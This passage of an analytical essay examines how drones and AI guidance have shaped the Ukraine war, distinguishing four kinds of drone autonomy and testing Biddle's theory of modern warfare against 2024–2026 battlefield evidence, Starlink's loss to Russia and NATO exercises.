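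Real attempts are not independent, because one cause can defeat every drone in a series. If a jammer is on half the time and stops every drone, and each drone has a 40% chance of a hit when the jammer is off, the average success rate is still 20%. But a crew that sends eleven drones in quick succession has only about a 50% chance of a hit, and sending fifty would hardly improve it. Jajcay's commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on. Fog, darkness and a bad batch of components have a similar effect. Dependence can also help the attacker, since a first hit that immobilises a vehicle makes the second much easier.

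This makes resistance to jamming more valuable than the simple formula implies, because it removes a cause of failure that drones share. AI guidance may introduce another, because if every drone carries the same model, a decoy that fools one will probably fool the others.

Guidance software also lets soldiers with less training fly drones. Jajcay says the basic Ukrainian course takes about five weeks and real proficiency can take months. According to Bondar, soldiers learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. For an army short of people, the time saved in training may matter as much as the hit rate.

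### Four functions behind the word "autonomous"

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered all of the robots remotely. Writers often call such systems autonomous when they mean only that nobody is on board. In drones that carry AI, the software may do any of four different jobs.

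The least controversial form of autonomy is navigation without satellite signals. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a belt of electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide along the border, and some navigate by comparing what their cameras see with stored images of the ground. Both sides regularly used this method by 2026. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* reports that Russian attack drones use optical navigation, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar wrote with Matt Mande in mid-2026, calls navigation aids routine in Ukraine. A drone that navigates alone may still need an operator to choose its target or fly the final approach. In 2025, operators still flew the final approach mostly by hand for the Lyutyi, the drone Ukraine used in many of its attacks on Russian refineries.

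Terminal guidance has spread more recently. Ukraine started buying AI-enhanced drones in 2024, but bought only 10,000 that year, about 0.5% of that year's total. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, neither army was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. By July 2026, AI-equipped drones had become common in attacks on Russian supply lines, as Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) describes. Guidance software is also reaching interceptors. hashmag.gr's *Πώς η Ουκρανία χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* describes a June 2026 launch of the P1-Sun Long, one of the first Ukrainian interceptors with AI, against a replica Shahed.

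Given these dates, pilots flying by hand, over radio or cable, must have caused nearly all of the casualties in Lee's 80% estimate, which he gathered in the summer of 2025.

Target recognition software marks objects in the drone's video that it classifies as trucks, guns or soldiers. Bondar and Mande call it routine in Ukraine, and *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that both Russia and Ukraine have used AI to recognise targets in combat. Software can recognise a target without deciding whether to attack it, and much of the confusion about the Hornet comes from treating recognition as a decision to attack.

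The Hornet is a small fixed-wing attack drone from the American company Swift Beat. The more detailed accounts describe it as combining target recognition with terminal guidance, while a human still chooses the target. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*, citing the German newspaper BILD, says that the software highlights and ranks possible targets and an operator approves the ones to strike. Euromaidan Press (2026) adds that the drone can finish its attack if it loses contact with the operator. The French-language article *L'Ukraine utilise des drones Hornet dotés d'IA pour mener des frappes* (June 2026) makes a broader claim, that the Hornet carries out strikes "en toute autonomie" (in full autonomy).

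Full autonomy, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target without a human decision about that target, is much rarer. Russia's V2U is the strongest candidate. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, said in mid-May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day in several areas and training the AI as it went, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Even 50 a day is a small fraction of the thousands of drones the two armies launch daily.

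Bondar has given two different answers on whether Russia has fielded fully autonomous drones. CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, a podcast episode from April 2026, discusses her claim that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". A few months later, she and Mande wrote that nobody had fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself and that the V2U came closest, but later in the same paper they said Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems. Different definitions may explain part of this. They use end-to-end autonomy to mean that a drone takes a goal and works out everything else, including its route and method of attack. A drone could pick its own target without meeting that definition. But it is easier to tell from a wreck what a drone was equipped to do than who made the decision on a particular flight, so the evidence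 supports little more than "likely".

Ukraine may have used fully autonomous drones to kill earlier, on a very small scale. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, traces the story to a drone developer who spoke to New Scientist. The developer said the drones lost contact with their operators after entering the area, where dead soldiers and destroyed vehicles were later found. Because contact was lost, nobody saw the drones select targets, and a developer has an interest in making such a claim. Even if the account is accurate, the technology did not go into wide use.

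### The forecast of a "new paradigm"

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre that Ukraine's defence ministry founded in March 2026, told Reuters that June that AI was already forming a new paradigm of warfare. He predicted that separate AI systems would merge into one network overseeing the battlefield, and that within three to five years, if the war went on, Ukraine and Russia would be fighting a "war of operating systems". The same article, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), notes that pilots still fly most of the drones and that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop for combat decisions.

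Zagorodnyuk's view that most of the intelligence in the system is still human better describes 2026. Bondar and Mande estimate that an FPV strike typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Tsvok's forecast for 2030 may prove right, but the single network at its centre is still a goal.

AI does save a lot of work in processing intelligence, away from the drones. A Ukrainian system called Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, sifts thousands of messages from soldiers' group chats, and passes what it finds to Delta. Its founder told Bondar that it cuts human labour by about 99%. That is a seller's estimate, but current AI transcribes and sorts well, so a large saving is plausible.

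The war has therefore been a demanding test of data-sorting software and of small vision models running on cheap chips, against an enemy who jams signals and sets out decoys. It has been much less of a test of AI that plans operations. Hunder reports that Ukraine uses AI to help plan combat operations, and that a senior Ukrainian air defence commander worries about Russia using it to plan drone and missile attacks on cities. In both cases, officials describe the benefit as speed. They offer no evidence that AI makes better plans than a human staff would, or that it has planned a campaign.

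## Does the front still behave as Biddle's theory predicts?

### Biddle's case from the first eighteen months

In *Back in the Trenches*, a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Biddle argued that after a year and a half of fighting, the often new weapons in Ukraine had produced mostly familiar results. He notes that Russia lost between 50 and 96% of its active tanks in the first 350 days, depending on whether one uses photographs of wrecks or the Ukrainian defence ministry's figures, and Ukraine lost at least 51%. But Germany lost 113% of its opening stock of tanks in 1943 (the figure can exceed 100% because armies lose replacements too), and Britain lost 98% in four days at Amiens in 1918. Few people concluded then that the tank was obsolete. Biddle also notes that Ukraine lost more than a third of its pre-war air force in almost 18 months, whereas the Luftwaffe lost two and a half times its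 opening strength in 1943 alone.

His artillery comparison is less reliable. Ukrainian guns, often with drones finding their targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023), a shorter version of the essay, describes this as steady growth of about 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year. But the estimate for Ukraine relies on the Ukrainian ministry's count of Russian losses and on an assumption about what share of them artillery caused, and it is more than two and a half times the Second World War figure.

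Biddle then compares how much ground attackers took. Russia seized more than 100,000 square kilometres in the first month of the invasion, and Ukraine retook about 6,000 around Kharkiv in September 2022. Russia's attack on Bakhmut, by contrast, took ten months, and Russia suffered perhaps 60,000 to 100,000 casualties. Results in the world wars were just as uneven. Germany's spring offensives of 1918 gained some 10,000 square kilometres with almost no tanks, while its attack at Kursk in 1943 failed with plenty of them. Biddle reasons that if the same weapons are present in both breakthroughs and stalemates, they cannot decide which one occurs.

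Biddle thinks exposure and skill decide battles. By his estimate, a single volley from an artillery battalion can wipe out 100 soldiers massed on a 200-yard front. If they spread out over a front of 1,000 yards and a depth of 200, it hits fewer than ten, and perhaps five if they are also partly concealed. Most armies can learn to survive this way, but taking ground on a large scale is much harder, because infantry, armour, artillery and engineers have to work together while moving. In a later essay, *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, Biddle blames the failure of Ukraine's 2023 offensive on Russia's deep, prepared defences. He writes that a breakthrough has long required defences that are shallow or badly prepared, or defenders who are poorly supplied or unwilling to fight.

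Other sceptics reached similar conclusions. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) treats air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones must evade enemy sensors much as piloted aircraft do. The paper addresses claims about larger drones, such as those Azerbaijan used in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, so its argument applies poorly to drones that armies buy by the million and expect to lose. Stacie Pettyjohn, an American defence analyst, studied the war in Ukraine in *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024). She also concluded that the change was gradual, but found that drones were already making it harder to concentrate forces and achieve surprise.

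### A front held by drones

Most of this evidence predates the front of 2026, where Ukraine has five or six infantry soldiers per kilometre and Russian assault groups have shrunk to between two and four soldiers. Such dispersion could be the modern system carried further. Biddle calculates that nineteenth-century armies typically put about 1,000 to 10,000 soldiers on each square kilometre of battlefield. By 1945 the figure had fallen to about 10 to 100. If Ukraine's forward infantry occupy a strip one kilometre deep, there are five or six of them per square kilometre. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the drone crews further back, but it fits a trend that was under way long before drones.

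Soldiers can also still hide. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, describe Ukrainian troops advancing and resupplying at night, in bad weather or under trees, when Russian drones are least able to spot them. The Economist's *Wars Are Hard to Win* (2026), an essay by its outgoing defence editor, says the battlefield's new transparency is real but always partial and sporadic.

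But the modern system was also a way to attack. In May 2025 a US Army officer and an instructor at the army's staff college suggested in *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones* (Salinas and LeVay) that drones might be undermining it, because a cheap drone can find and follow soldiers who are already behind cover. Distance may be the bigger problem. Michael Kofman, an American analyst of the war, says in Hvylya's interview *15 Soldiers per Kilometer* that the kill zone reaches 15 and sometimes 25 kilometres from the front line. In 1918 suppressing fire had to protect infantry while they crossed only a few hundred metres. Infantry who walk 20 kilometres at 4 kilometres an hour are exposed for five hours, and no artillery can suppress scattered drone crews for that long.

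Davis considers this the real change, and thinks the usual argument about whether drones favour attack or defence misses it. He borrows Jack Watling's question about Nagorno-Karabakh: how does a force reach the enemy while it is still strong enough to fight?

Soldiers who do reach a forward position may spend months underground, where concealment keeps them alive but leaves them able to do little else. ChinaTalk describes men who cannot go outside and who eventually stop caring much about their own survival and lose their effectiveness.

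Two operations bear on whether attackers can still break through. In August 2024 Ukrainian brigades crossed a lightly defended border into Russia's Kursk region, and within about two weeks Ukraine claimed to control more than 1,000 square kilometres. Biddle would expect such a gain against a shallow defence, with or without drones. A year later, near the town of Dobropillia in Donetsk region, Russian infantry slipped between Ukrainian positions on foot and got more than 10 kilometres behind the line. Heavier units did not follow in strength, and Ukrainian reserves counterattacked and cut off many of the infantry. Biddle can explain this too, since Ukraine had reserves and Russia was not using combined arms. His critics can answer that drones kept Russia from sending armour through the gap.

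### What would refute Biddle

Biddle's theory would be wrong if drones kept stopping attackers who were demonstrably good at combined arms, had concealed their approach and had suppressed the defenders, even when the defences were shallow and had no reserves. The theory would also be damaged, though less so, if units that had verifiably dispersed and hidden well still lost most of their soldiers.

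There is no clear case of either so far, partly because the conditions for a test have been missing. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), writes in *America's Drone Delusion* (2025) that both armies lost so many armoured formations and elite units early in the war that neither has managed large-scale combined-arms manoeuvre since mid-2023. Kursk is a partial exception, but the attack there hit an unprepared sector.

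Ukraine's defence is also hard to classify. Its infantry is spread very thin, so by Biddle's reasoning a skilled attacker should be able to break through. But it is one of the deepest defences in history if drone crews 10 or 20 kilometres back count as depth. Counting them seems reasonable, since they keep hitting attackers who have passed the first line, but it saves the theory by giving a new weapon a role that Biddle assigned to positions and reserves. His account of how troops survive has held up well, though his account of how they attack has hardly been tested since 2023.

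### Ground gained and lost

Russia advanced throughout 2025 but took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory that year. In *Russia's Battlefield Woes in Ukraine*, Jones and McCabe (2025) found that the Russian advance was significantly slower than the offensives at Galicia in 1914 (1,580 metres a day), Gorizia in 1916 (500 metres) and Belleau Wood in 1918 (410 metres). Biddle's theory and the view that drones have made attack impractical both predict slow progress against a deep defence, so the pace alone does not favour either.

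In 2026 the balance of territorial gains began to shift toward Ukraine. Ukraine retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days of February, according to Horowitz and colleagues. In April Russia gained only 141 square kilometres, according to the Ukrainian monitoring group DeepState. The Kyiv Independent compares this with the Ukrainian defence minister's figure of 35,203 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded that month, which works out at about 250 for each square kilometre gained. In May, the Wall Street Journal's *Ukraine's New Air Power Paradigm* reports, the Institute for the Study of War said that Ukraine had started to liberate more ground than it was losing, for the first time since 2023.

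Ukraine's commander-in-chief says Ukraine has regained more than 1,200 square kilometres. This is one side's claim, and it may not be a net gain. Even if accurate, it is about 0.2% of the country, or a fifth of what Ukraine retook around Kharkiv in September 2022. Ukraine has regained some of the initiative but has not achieved a breakthrough that would show how a skilled army can attack through a modern kill zone.

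### Drones, Starlink and Ukraine's recovery

Horowitz and colleagues, who all previously worked for the US Department of Defense, attribute the February gains "in large part" to the growth of Ukraine's drone operations. Their explanation is plausible. Ukraine's strikes behind the front now hit radars and electronic warfare sites as well as supply routes. Russian forces lose information and have to disperse, and some roads they had used since 2022 have become impassable. Kofman's account of 2025 fits this. Ukraine began the year with large advantages in drones, and Russia narrowed them while also gaining ground.

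But drone fleets grow over months, so a gain of 200 square kilometres in five days suggests a more sudden cause. Russia's loss of Starlink, the American satellite internet service, is a strong candidate. According to ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, Russian developers started fitting Starlink terminals to drones at scale in January 2026, which extended the range of FPV drones and threatened Ukrainian supply lines. Within weeks, Russian forces lost access to the network. Horowitz and colleagues mention Starlink only as an example of a supplier Ukraine cannot fully rely on, and do not consider how losing it affected Russia.

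Losing Starlink would resemble suppression in Biddle's sense, because Russian defenders would briefly be unable to see or coordinate while attackers crossed dangerous ground. The effect should have been strongest at first and faded as Russian units found substitutes, so it explains February better than May.

Manpower probably mattered more by the spring. Finnish President Alexander Stubb, cited by the Wall Street Journal, said Russia was suffering about 35,000 casualties a month in 2026 and recruiting about 27,000 men. A shortfall of 8,000 a month would weaken any offensive. This explanation is largely compatible with the drone explanation, since drones cause most of the casualties. The Kyiv Independent adds that Ukrainian troops had learned to counter Russian infiltration, which is a change in tactics as much as in equipment.

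Drones are probably the largest cause of the longer recovery, because they inflict losses and cut off supplies. The five days in February, which Horowitz and colleagues use as their leading example, are weaker evidence for this than the months that followed.

### Would other armies face the same front?

All of this evidence comes from two armies that are short of trained troops and cannot control the air. Perhaps drones dominate only because neither army can manoeuvre.

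In 2025 Salinas and LeVay called FPV drones a military revolution and compared them to the arquebus, an early musket that transformed war once Spain combined it with pikemen in a new formation, the tercio. They wanted a nine-soldier drone squad in every infantry platoon. In February 2026 they withdrew the claim in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* They now argued that cavalry dominated medieval Europe because states could no longer train disciplined infantry, and that drones similarly dominate in Ukraine because Russia cannot coordinate infantry, armour and aircraft. They expect drones to be "dangerous but limited" against an army that can do so.

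They acknowledge that nothing new from the front changed their minds. Salinas had been reading military history for his doctoral exams. Their reversal is therefore stronger as an argument from analogy than as evidence about drones, and the analogy is incomplete, because Ukraine has not broken through Russia's main defences since 2022 either. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet seen two large mobile forces with drones fight before either has dug in.

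Bronk makes a more practical case in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*. Defense News' *NATO beware, drones can't replace tanks, experts warn* (2025) quoted the essay in August 2025, when some in the alliance were asking whether to buy $500 drones instead of $5 million tanks. Bronk argues against this because Russia has the world's best defences against drones, and Ukraine's reliance on drones lets Russia keep improving those defences. He adds that Ukraine was still losing ground despite using millions of drones, and that NATO could get more from its existing air power. A guided bomb costing $20,000 to $30,000 can destroy a command post or an armoured vehicle once aircraft can get close enough.

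The events of 2026 have weakened his point about lost ground. His strongest observation is that drones depend on other weapons. Minefields hem in Russian soldiers, and artillery, missiles and glide bombs force them to disperse, before drones kill them. If an army bought drones instead of those weapons, its drones would be less effective than Ukraine's.

Zagorodnyuk's account of layered air implies that a NATO brigade would still have to move beneath small drones that its jets could not stop, which would make drones more than "poor man's airpower". Bronk partly accepts this, because he regards defences against drones as a basic requirement for any NATO army that has to fight Russia. They disagree mainly about whether air power could destroy enough drone crews, depots and command posts to let ground forces mass again. No air force has tried this against an enemy that uses as many drones as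 Ukraine or Russia.

Exercises offer some evidence of how Western units would cope with drones. At Combined Resolve, held in Bavaria in April and May 2026, Ukrainian drone teams joined the opposing force against an American armoured brigade that had standard electronic warfare and anti-drone equipment. Andreasen (2026), in *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan*, reports that dust from the brigade's moving vehicles helped the drones find them within minutes, and that the simulated strikes eliminated the brigade. The controllers had to return vehicles to the scenario to keep the exercise going. Ukrainian drone operators had also inflicted heavy simulated losses on NATO troops at Hedgehog, an exercise in Estonia in May 2025.

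These results count against the idea that drones work only against badly trained Russians. However, Andreasen coordinated the Ukrainian participation and hoped that a defeat would push the army to buy drones faster, so he is not a neutral witness. Simulated strikes may also succeed more often than real ones, given how many FPV drones fail in combat, and an exercise for one brigade cannot reproduce the air campaign on which Bronk's argument depends. The result is also consistent with Biddle's theory, since he would expect armoured vehicles to suffer when they drive across open country in a cloud of dust. A better test would be to train the same brigade for a year to hide from drones and attack their crews, then repeat the exercise to see whether it could still take ground.

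Iran's drone attacks in 2026 involved a very different pair of opponents. Scharre (2026), an American defence analyst, calls the conflict the United States' first experience of a new era, in which cheap drones and AI let smaller states fight more effectively than their size would suggest. The attacks show that a country with a weak air force can use such drones against one with a very strong air force, so their usefulness does not depend on a stalemate in the air. But Bronk can point to Israel's air campaign against Iran in 2025, in which conventional jets severely damaged a country that had huge numbers of drones. Neither campaign involved armies trying to take ground from each other, so neither can show whether Biddle is right about land battle.
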